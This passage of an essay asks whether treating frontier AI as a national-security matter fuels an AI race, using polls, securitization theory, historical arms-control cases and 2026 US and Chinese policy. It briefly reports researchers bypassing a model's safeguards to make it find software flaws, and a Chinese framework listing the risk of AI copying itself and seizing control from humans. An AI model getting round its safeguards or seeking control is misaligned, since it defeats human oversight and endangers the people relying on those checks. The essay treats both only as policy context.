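Attitudes to safety rules are different. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April poll of 2,702 registered voters by Swartz's firm, Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even when the question warned that China might take the lead. In a seven-country experiment described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people compared hypothetical sets of AI rules and, on average, favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones.

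Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of Americans called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and that Americans were three times as likely to think China was ahead as to think their own country was. Taken together, the polls suggest that many people want to lead, and will support weapons if a rival builds them, without regarding safety rules as weakness. Of the steps in the mechanism, the idea that safety rules are weakness has the least support in public opinion.

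Opinion polls cannot show that governments think the same way as the public. A few officials decide how fast a state develops AI, and unlike survey participants, they see secret estimates and hear from lobbyists. A poll also records one side's answer at one moment, whereas a race depends on two governments reacting to each other over years. The audience that has to accept a securitizing move may also be small, perhaps a handful of people on a congressional committee in the case of a defence contract. Voters in these polls wanted stricter rules, but their government had already revoked some existing ones.

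### Which came first, the race or the language?

Defenders of security talks make a strong argument that the objection reverses cause and effect. Companies and states may already be racing for other reasons, in which case talk of a race describes the competition rather than causing it.

Commercial rivalry is an obvious possible cause of racing besides the security frame. Conn's *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017), published the same year as China's AI plan, said that developers had plenty of incentive to be first, since the winners would gain money, prestige and market power. None of those incentives requires a foreign enemy. The historian Niall Ferguson, cited in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), sees two arms races at once, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. *The Algorithms of August* (2018),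 from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, argues that countries and companies everywhere will compete to develop AI because the technology resembles electricity more than a weapon.

Spending figures also support the reply. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at about $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Until 2024, at least, private investors funded most of the acceleration. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the real race is between American companies supports the reply as well as the objection, because if the story of a race with China is mostly fiction, it cannot be what made those companies start racing.

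A security frame may still have made the race harder to slow down. Companies have used it against safety laws, as when opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the merging of economic and security goals as a critical asset for American firms, which can expect their government's patronage in return. A third possibility, then, is that commercial rivalry produces the security language, which in turn protects the rivalry from regulation.

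Chip policy is harder to classify. A 2025 essay in Phenomenal World argues that American limits on chip sales were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which tougher American measures push a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. A Chinese firm that designs its own chips because it can't buy American ones is reacting to a policy, and would do so even if Washington had never framed AI as a matter of survival. But American officials justified that policy partly by the need to stop China from reaching AGI first, so the security frame could still have caused the reaction indirectly, by helping to bring about the policy.

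Timing could help separate these explanations. If security language drives the race, companies should shorten their safety tests, and governments should raise spending or remove rules, after officials adopt that language, even when no rival has released anything new. If commercial competition drives it, these changes should follow competitors' product releases, including those from American companies that nobody calls a security threat.

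January 2025 shows why such tests need care. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. His AI adviser David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right. But officials can hardly have drafted the revocation in response to a model released that day, so Sacks was probably using R1 to justify a decision they had already made. A researcher who looked only at the month would see a Chinese advance followed by American deregulation.

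The other approach is to compare countries, but the objection predicts that a security frame in one country also speeds up its rivals, which would distort the comparison. Suppose American laboratories cut their safety testing from 12 weeks to eight after Washington starts to talk about survival, while Chinese laboratories go from 12 weeks to ten. An analyst might attribute two weeks of the American cut to commercial pressure, because both countries lost them, and the other two to the frame. But if Chinese laboratories hurried because of what Washington said, the frame could have caused all four weeks. Laboratories in a third country, outside the rivalry, would make a better comparison, although they also have to keep pace with American products to sell their own.

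## What happened when other dangers became security matters?

Frontier AI is too recent for anyone to tell whether security language causes the AI race or results from it. Governments began treating other dangers as security matters in the 1940s, and historians know how those attempts turned out.

### Sears's explanation

Nathan Sears, the political scientist whose thesis Futerman relies on, made the most ambitious attempt to learn from such cases. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) warned that a national security frame could make threats to humanity worse. He developed the argument in the thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023).

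Sears starts from the fact that no world body has the authority to act for humanity, so the response to a threat to everyone depends on the great powers. They can fear the danger itself, which makes mutual restraint sensible, or fear that a rival will master it first, which leads them to try to get ahead. Both views usually circulate at once. Sears argues that the great powers can agree on exceptional measures only when fear of the danger itself prevails. Otherwise, the result is what he calls macrosecuritization failure, in which someone with a good claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger.

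He names three conditions that decide which view wins:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- how much power the domestic groups making security claims have over their audiences, and what those groups want;
- what political leaders believe about the threats they face.

Summaries of the thesis list about ten cases, including the ozone hole and nuclear winter, which count as at least partial successes. Sears studied only three in detail: international control of atomic energy (1942 to 1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972) and AI since 2014.

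His theory supports only part of the securitization objection. He blames the framing of dangers as national security matters, and he wanted governments to use the language of survival on behalf of humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that a few powerful states would then decide what humanity needs.

### The plan to share the atom

The United States began building the atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. In November 1944 American intelligence officers captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon, but the project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the project no longer had its original purpose. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose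 was to subdue the Soviet Union.

Some of the scientists were already thinking about the post-war world. A comparison from that period, cited in lecture slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), likened the world to two machine gunners in a small room, each with an obvious reason to fire first. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada took up the scientists' case, declaring that there was no defence against atomic weapons and that civilisation depended on international control, which would let nations share the civilian benefits without the military danger. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, had endorsed the humanity frame.

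According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Soviet Union agreed with the United States and Britain in December 1945 to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The commission answered to the Security Council on security matters, so the talks took place in something close to a security venue.

The American proposal came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, supplied many of the proposal's ideas. The consultants rejected a system in which states ran their own atomic plants and inspectors watched for cheating, because a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium. Inspectors would have had to judge the intentions of a government that already had most of what it needed for a bomb.

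The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would itself run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the larger reactors. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would no longer need to ask what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so if a government seized those on its territory, its rivals would still have others.

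Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, partly because the Senate trusted him. Baruch told the commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the international authority but added penalties that no state could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a simple ban on atomic weapons.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
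|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority, through ownership or management | Each state |
| Who punishes a violator | Left largely open | The United Nations, with no veto | Each state, under its own laws |
| When American bombs go | At a later stage, with the timing left open | After controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

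The last row mattered most. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building them. Both governments agreed that the bomb threatened everyone, but each still wanted the other to go first.

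The talks still produced some agreement in September 1946, when the commission's scientific committee, which included Soviet members, unanimously concluded that nothing in the known science made effective control of atomic energy impossible. On 30 December the commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council, so the approval had no practical effect. The commission stopped work in 1949, weeks before the first Soviet atomic test.

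Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this history that radical plans for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be shallow and cynical. Some American officials valued the Baruch Plan mainly because a refusal would make the Soviet Union look bad. Stalin never seems to have considered giving up his own bomb.

### Who controlled the atom at home

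During the diplomatic debate about sharing atomic energy, Congress argued about who should control it in the United States. The War Department drafted the first bill, which reached Congress in October 1945. It would have allowed serving military officers to run the new atomic agency and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected, formed a lobby and helped to stall the bill. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced another, which put a civilian commission in charge.

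News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the Senate was considering McMahon's bill. Senators added a military committee to advise the civilian commission and turned the section on spreading scientific information into one on controlling it. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, seven weeks after Baruch's speech.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of "restricted data", which covered almost everything about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power. This information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if the government had never seen it. The worst offences carried the death penalty. The Act also barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Because talks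 on safeguards failed, the ban stayed in place until Congress loosened it in 1954.

The ban also covered Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. American secrecy strengthened the case for an independent weapon, but it did not start the project, because ministers had already approved a reactor to produce plutonium more than a year earlier. The decision had little to do with seeing the United States as an enemy.

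### Did the frame do the harm?

Of the three harms the securitization objection predicts, secrecy is the clearest in the atomic case. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was stricter than the wartime army had been, which published a general account of the project within a week of Hiroshima. A scandal over real Soviet spies explains much of the change. But secrecy failed at its main purpose of protecting the bomb's design, because Soviet agents had already copied the American plutonium design. The Soviet Union tested a close imitation of it in August 1949.

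Military control did not follow as simply as the objection predicts. The army had run the project since 1942, before most members of Congress knew it existed, and the 1946 law transferred it to a civilian commission. Civilian control had some substance, since Truman refused in 1948 to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, but the commission still spent most of its effort on weapons. The scientists' campaign suggests that organised domestic opposition can win a dispute over who controls a technology even when everyone regards it as a matter of survival. The scientists had less success in opposing secrecy, where each new spy story helped their opponents.

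The arms race did follow, but its timing doesn't fit the talks as a cause. Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch spoke, so nothing diplomats said in New York can have prompted that decision. Declassified figures put the American stockpile at nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and 299 by 1950, after the Soviet test. Those increases follow the quarrel between the two countries more closely than any change in how they talked about the bomb.

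The continuation of the Manhattan Project after November 1944 is better evidence for the objection. Its official reason had disappeared, but the money, laboratories and people were in place, and the war with Japan and suspicion of Moscow supplied new reasons. This fits Futerman's doubt that a government could build a lead out of fear and then choose to slow down. It does not prove that the security framing kept the project going, because a government at war was unlikely to drop a nearly finished weapon, however it had described the original threat.

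On the whole, rivalry explains the racing better than security framing does, while the framing explains more of the secrecy. The 1946 case also gives little support to the idea that security venues cause the harm. The most open work took place in the United Nations commission, with published plans and scientists from both sides reading the same evidence, while the secrecy law came from a national legislature that same summer.

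### Two agreements that security officials reached

Of the three cases Sears examines in detail, only the effort to control biological weapons succeeded. Britain proposed in 1968 that governments negotiate on them separately from chemical weapons, and on 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union agreed to separate negotiations in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, making or stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972.

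Diplomats negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention in a security venue, a disarmament conference in Geneva, yet two harms that the objection predicts, secrecy and military control, decreased. American research on biological weapons had been a military project since 1941, and Vogel (2021), in *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, traces the part that secrecy played in it. After President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, the government destroyed its stocks and turned part of the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick over to cancer research. The work became more civilian because officials treated biological weapons as a security question and decided they were not worth having.

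When Nixon renounced biological weapons, he appealed publicly to humanity's interests, saying that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". But his advisers had told him that germs were unreliable on a battlefield, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The last two reasons are purely about national security. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues, in the case of nuclear weapons, that protecting humanity will succeed only if states see it as in their own national security interest. If so, appeals to humanity and to national security need not compete, and the biological case may show only that states easily give up weapons they don't much want.

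That would limit its value for AI, which generals and companies want very much. The same reasoning makes the agreement look fragile, because interests can change. The Hoover Institution (2025) warns that weapons designed to target people with particular DNA would undermine one of Nixon's reasons, presumably the fear that a disease would spread out of control.

The convention's success is also doubtful. In his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), Belfield asks whether it should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, so when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the outside world could only guess what had happened. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The convention succeeded if success means agreeing on a common danger, but not if it means ending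 that danger. Sears defines failure in terms of the danger, so the Soviet programme is a serious problem for his theory.

Belfield also suggests missile defence control as a case that Sears could have used. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two sites with 100 interceptors each. Under the logic of strategic stability, a large missile defence system on one side would have driven the other to build far more missiles.

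The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the closest historical match to what supporters of AI talks want. Military and diplomatic officials, each concerned with their own nation's survival, negotiated it behind closed doors and restrained a technology that both sides had started to deploy. A study of the Baruch Plan that the U.S. Congress published the same year expressed hope that the end of the "deadly, costly competition" might be in sight. That was too optimistic, because both sides went on fitting more warheads to each missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. But the treaty held back one part of the arms race for 30 years, without either government putting humanity first.

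### AIDS, the climate and cyberattacks

Security bodies took up the remaining cases, which did not at first involve a weapon that rivals were competing to build. On 10 January 2000 the Security Council held its first meeting on a health issue, a debate on HIV/AIDS. Stefan Elbe's 2006 article *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* remains the best-known account of the benefits and costs. Elbe thought security language could bring money and political attention to a disease that rich countries had neglected. But he feared it would give more influence to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which might override the rights of people living with HIV. He feared it would let governments treat their soldiers and elites first. It could also make patients look like a threat, when activists had spent years trying to persuade the public that they were not.

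The Council's resolution that July dealt mostly with peacekeepers, which partly supports the worry about priorities. In 2003 George W. Bush announced a five-year, $15 billion AIDS plan. But he called it "a work of mercy", and the price of treatment had fallen in the meantime from over $10,000 a year per patient to a few hundred dollars, so cheap drugs and religious campaigners might have produced the plan without the Security Council. For AI, the case suggests that security attention can bring resources without a takeover by the armed forces. But Elbe's concern about who gets protected first applies to any government that secures its own command systems and leaves hospitals to buy what protection they can.

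Environmental problems reached the security debate earlier. Hough's history of the idea notes that the American diplomat George Kennan ranked the damage done by modern industry with nuclear war as a supreme danger, and that Jessica Mathews, a former White House official, later called for states to treat ozone depletion, climate change and deforestation as security matters. Deudney, whose warning about "us" and "them" Wæver repeated, responded to this view in his 1990 article *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security*. He accepted that nationalism is a powerful way to motivate people, but thought it would weaken the sense of a shared planet that environmental policy needs. He also doubted that environmental damage would cause wars between states, and argued that security institutions tend to be secretive and remote from citizens, whereas protecting the environment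 requires millions of people to change what they do. He objected to using nationalism to address a problem that armies cannot solve, but he did not reject the idea of threats to humanity. Deudney (2024) writes that nuclear weapons gave humanity the means of "committing species suicide".

Only some of Deudney's argument about pollution applies to AI. His point about shared feeling is the same worry that Sears had. But a sudden lead in frontier AI could plausibly cause a war, even if pollution would not. His remark about institutions partly applies. A few companies build frontier AI, so a central authority could control them more easily than millions of car owners, but the people who find its faults are scattered across many countries.

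The Security Council first debated climate change in 2007, at Britain's request, and returned to it several times. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate risk a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict and asked the Secretary-General for a report. Twelve members voted for it, India voted against, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Whatever their motives, Russia and India made a version of the securitization objection, arguing that climate change belonged in the United Nations' climate negotiations, where all countries have a say.

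Fourteen years of debate on climate change at the Security Council did little visible harm. No army took over climate policy, and governments concluded the Paris Agreement in the ordinary climate negotiations in 2015. The debate also achieved little. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* cites Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's 1998 explanation that the problem is global but its effects are local, so no single pressure pushes governments together. The climate case is therefore weak evidence for either side. It shows that a security body can take up a problem without displacing civilian negotiations, but the countries involved were not racing to build anything.

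Cyberattacks are a closer match to frontier AI, because states compete to develop them in secret. Russia first raised the subject in 1998 in the General Assembly committee that handles disarmament and international security, where it has remained. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. That December hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine, which Western governments blamed on Russian military intelligence.

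The next UN expert group on cyber norms broke down in 2017. The process recovered through a second forum open to every member state, which governments agreed in July 2025 to make permanent. The diplomats in these talks published their reports instead of classifying them. But the norms lack enforcement, and the major powers built up their military cyber forces throughout the talks. There is little sign that the talks sped up this buildup, since the United States had set up its Cyber Command years before the norms existed. A committee on AI might similarly produce agreed norms of conduct without much effect on what states build.

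### Few cases, and none of them like AI

Sears's theory has more conditions than his two cases can separate. In 1946 the balance of power was unsettled, one side's security agencies had just won a world war, and both leaders distrusted each other. Around 1970 the nuclear balance was steadier, few generals cared about germ weapons, and Nixon wanted better relations with Moscow. All three conditions arguably changed together, so the two cases don't show which one mattered or whether the frame had any effect of its own. A fair test also needs evidence of which frame leaders held before they decided, because inferring the frame from the outcome would make the theory true by construction.

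Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a different explanation for some of the same failures. They argue that sovereign states assume they will exist indefinitely, so officials find it hard to accept that humanity might end and come to treat a threat to it as something the world can live with. They find this pattern in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. If they are right, states can do too little even without rivalry, and putting AI in a civilian forum would not solve the problem.

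The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion. Scholars pick famous dangers whose outcomes they already know, and dangers that officials dealt with quietly leave less of a record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use comparisons with nuclear weapons, shows how much their conclusions depend on which part of the Cold War they choose. Studies of the arms race emphasise fear and deterrence, while one study of the Soviet-American space race emphasises prestige, which leads governments to race even when they don't feel threatened.

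China, the rival that matters most for AI, is almost absent from this history. The People's Republic did not exist in 1946, did not join the biological weapons convention until 1984, and was not a party to any of the successful bilateral arms control treaties described here. The book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* does examine how Beijing has used and responded to appeals to humanity's survival. It covers the Cold War, nuclear weapons and the climate.

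The technologies differ as well. Control of the atom in 1946 depended on uranium, which came from a limited number of mines and had to be processed in large, visible plants, whereas a trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy. The world had also seen what the bomb could do, while governments still disagree about how powerful AI will become. Nobody was selling atomic power to the public in 1946, but companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from frontier models. A plan to put the dangerous work under an international authority would therefore have to deal with commercial owners, which Acheson and Lilienthal did not.

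Sears's AI case is the least settled of the three. He defended the thesis a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and died in March 2023, so he judged the case a failure when it had barely begun. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. As in November 1945, governments had declared a common danger before they had agreed to give anything up.

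## Do states already treat frontier AI as a security matter?

The main reply to the securitization objection is that rival powers already treat frontier AI as a security matter. Statements like the Bletchley declaration are not enough to show this, because governments could sign them without changing anything else they did. Whether the reply is right depends on what counts as a security matter, and scholars of securitization disagree about that.

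### Speech or practice

In the original theory, an issue is securitized when an audience accepts the claim that it is a security matter, so people can resist securitization by not making that claim, as Finland did about Soviet pressure.

Didier Bigo, a French scholar of policing and borders, argued in his work on migration that police, border guards and intelligence analysts turn an issue into a security matter through daily routines such as building databases, drawing up profiles and competing for budgets, without needing dramatic speeches. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that context matters as much as what a speaker says. A speaker succeeds when the audience already has reasons to feel insecure and sees the speaker as someone who would know. His later work also looked at the policy tools officials use.

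The effect of leaving frontier AI off a nuclear agenda depends on whether issues become security matters through speech or through practice. If they do so through speech, the omission withholds one of the statements that would securitize AI. If they do so through practice, a government could delete AI from every communiqué and little would change while its signals intelligence agency went on deciding which models were dangerous. The practice view also gives opponents of talks an argument, since a regular agenda item is itself a practice.

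Since the theories point to different evidence, it is safest to look at three levels separately:

- **Language:** officials describe frontier AI as a threat to survival, usually from a named adversary, and not as one risk among many.
- **Institutions:** security agencies gain a standing role, such as deciding which models need special handling.
- **Exceptional measures:** the government restricts the technology in ways it would not use for ordinary products, such as bans with secret reasons.

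### How American officials talk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the split between threat language and risk language by using software to tag passages in their 25 American texts with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization". They then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. Passages about risk outnumbered passages about threats by 1,135 to 383.

Their clearest contrast is between Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. The report refers to China 696 times.

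| Share of all coded passages | Biden's executive order | Commission's report |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| Militarization | 1.6% | 10.7% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an organisation's mandate shapes its language, so defence bodies talk about enemies while most civilian departments talk about risks. Two of the texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, used no security language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider whether the difference reflects the party in power, since most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term, but they had too few texts to tell.

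The study has a limit that matters for the main reply. It drew on documents from government websites that already discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so its results show how American officials differ when they discuss AI as a danger, but not how often they discuss it that way.

The texts also predate Trump's second term, when the language moved towards rivalry. In his order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump promises to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" and to enhance the country's "global AI dominance". According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has called AI a "national security issue"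 and rejected a pause because other countries would carry on.

That is security language, but it doesn't claim that survival is at stake. The June order names no adversary and contains as much praise for American companies as warning about anyone. Trump tends to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution and the internet.

### What American security agencies now do

The institutional evidence is stronger. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 gave security agencies ongoing duties concerning frontier models. It assigned classified testing for cyber dangers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and for nuclear dangers to the Energy Department. It also made foreign spying on the American AI industry a top intelligence priority. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, remained AI companies' main contact for voluntary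 testing.

Trump's June 2026 order gave the NSA a larger role. Several departments had 60 days to design a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section setting it up authorises compulsory licensing.

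Companies influenced the details. A May draft allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final text also added the commerce secretary to the officials the security agencies must consult.

This is securitization on Bigo's account, because an intelligence agency now decides which models count as dangerous, using a test that outsiders can't see. It isn't securitization on the original account, since a company can legally refuse to take part.

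In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the US intelligence chief, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, pointed out that an intelligence chief would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Emil Michael, the defence official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is a member. But so are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton himself is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology.

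The force's duties are mixed too. Trump wants it to keep America ahead of the world and to deal with consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and is chartered to recommend improvements under existing legal authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. So far, a security official leads a coordinating body with no new powers.

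The Justice Department set up its own task force, which includes its National Security Division and the FBI (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The task force aims to protect American leadership from misuse by foreign states and will also pursue ordinary fraud.

### Chips for sale

The United States has restricted AI hardware since October 2022, when it cited military reasons for barring the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. Few ordinary products face comparable restrictions.

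Trump's officials have since treated parts of these controls as negotiable. In August 2025 they agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow a stronger one for 25%. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, concludes in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) that it is unclear whether the controls are mainly meant to serve national security, raise revenue or support industry. European leaders worry that Washington could change any part of the policy in a deal with Beijing.

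A government that believed the nation's survival depended on a ban would hardly sell exemptions from it. Officials argue that Chinese companies that rely on American chips have less reason to develop their own. Even so, a policy that can change with the price looks more like hard bargaining over trade than a response to an emergency.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is closer to what securitization theory means by an exceptional measure. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend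 access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order cited national security but gave no details. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. That makes it better evidence for the main reply than the chip controls, which restrict hardware.

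The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, made by a Chinese company. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 kept very little from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it says that Commerce Department testers also rated its safeguards as extremely strong.

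The order fit the national frame closely. Anyone who learned the Amazon technique could have used it, but the order restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept his access while a foreign engineer at Anthropic lost hers. This may reflect the law more than what officials believed. Export controls regulate what foreigners can obtain, and Commerce may have had no other tool that worked within a day. Balzacq's interest in policy tools is relevant because a tool designed for rival states can turn a general safety problem into a problem about foreigners.

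The suspension was also short. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome an uneasy truce in which Anthropic still risked having the government turn off its models. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and called for the rules to become law and apply equally to all developers.

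That promise shows how an exceptional measure can affect a voluntary scheme. The June order had ruled out compulsory licensing under its own terms but left export law untouched. A company deciding whether to "volunteer" a model for testing now has to consider what happened to Fable 5.

### Accusations of copying

Developers can copy a model without stealing its weights by buying access to it and training their own weaker model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic cited distillation as one reason for its decision in September 2025 to stop serving companies majority-owned by entities from China or other "adversarial" countries. An executive expected the change to cost up to the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. No law required the change,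 so a private company had chosen to treat sales to its own customers as a security matter.

The accusations of copying continued in September 2026. By themselves, they are only statements, and they could as easily lead to an intellectual property lawsuit as to sanctions. But the June 2026 order had already made countering the theft of American AI one of its security aims, so officials who want to respond with security measures have a policy to cite.

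### What points the other way in Washington

On 29 September 2026, executives of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Using methods borrowed from company auditing, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with independent external auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams that do the checking. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech outlet iDNES.cz, reported that by December they had promised to appoint the auditors before the end of the year and hold the committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

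Congress has not passed a broad federal law on AI. If securitization requires an audience to grant special powers, then Congress, the most important American audience, has not yet granted them.

American practice also departs from the theory. Wæver expected a government that spoke of threats to claim more power over the issue, but Trump uses the rivalry with China mainly to argue for less power over AI companies. The state leaves the companies free to develop faster and steps in abruptly when it sees a foreign danger. Critics are right to connect the security frame with weaker regulation, but the result is harder to call a state takeover.

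### China's general doctrine of security

Jinghan Zeng's 2021 article *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* argues that Beijing presented AI as a security matter largely to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public within China. The message was persuasive because of China's historical anxiety about falling behind in technology and the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power. In the United States, companies have instead used security language to win over the government. Zeng warned that Beijing's strategy might undermine its aims for AI.

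The article appeared before ChatGPT and covers AI in general, so it can't show how Chinese leaders see frontier systems. Their security doctrine doesn't single out frontier systems either. In 2014 Xi Jinping introduced a "holistic" approach to national security, which puts the party's political security first and extends to fields such as food, finance and culture. Official lists of these fields have since added AI.

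A doctrine this broad makes the word "security" less informative. In China the party can always act by decree and in secret, so an outsider can't easily tell when it has suspended ordinary politics. In 2025 the press reported that the authorities had discouraged leading AI researchers from travelling to the United States and told technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. Both measures would look exceptional in a democracy, but Beijing has put similar pressure on companies and experts in other fields.

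China's technical documents treat AI as a risk that regulators can manage, which is riskification even when the danger is catastrophic. A national standards committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and the series has now reached version 3.0. The first version sorted dangers by source and matched them with technical and managerial remedies. Its long list of risks included the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans, but it did not link this possibility to a foreign enemy.

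Chinese security scholars do study AI as a whole. In June 2026 CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* in a series on AI and international security. Its introduction, however, refers to the progress of human civilisation and to cooperation between the two countries, which their leaders had just agreed to discuss.

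### The same word for different things

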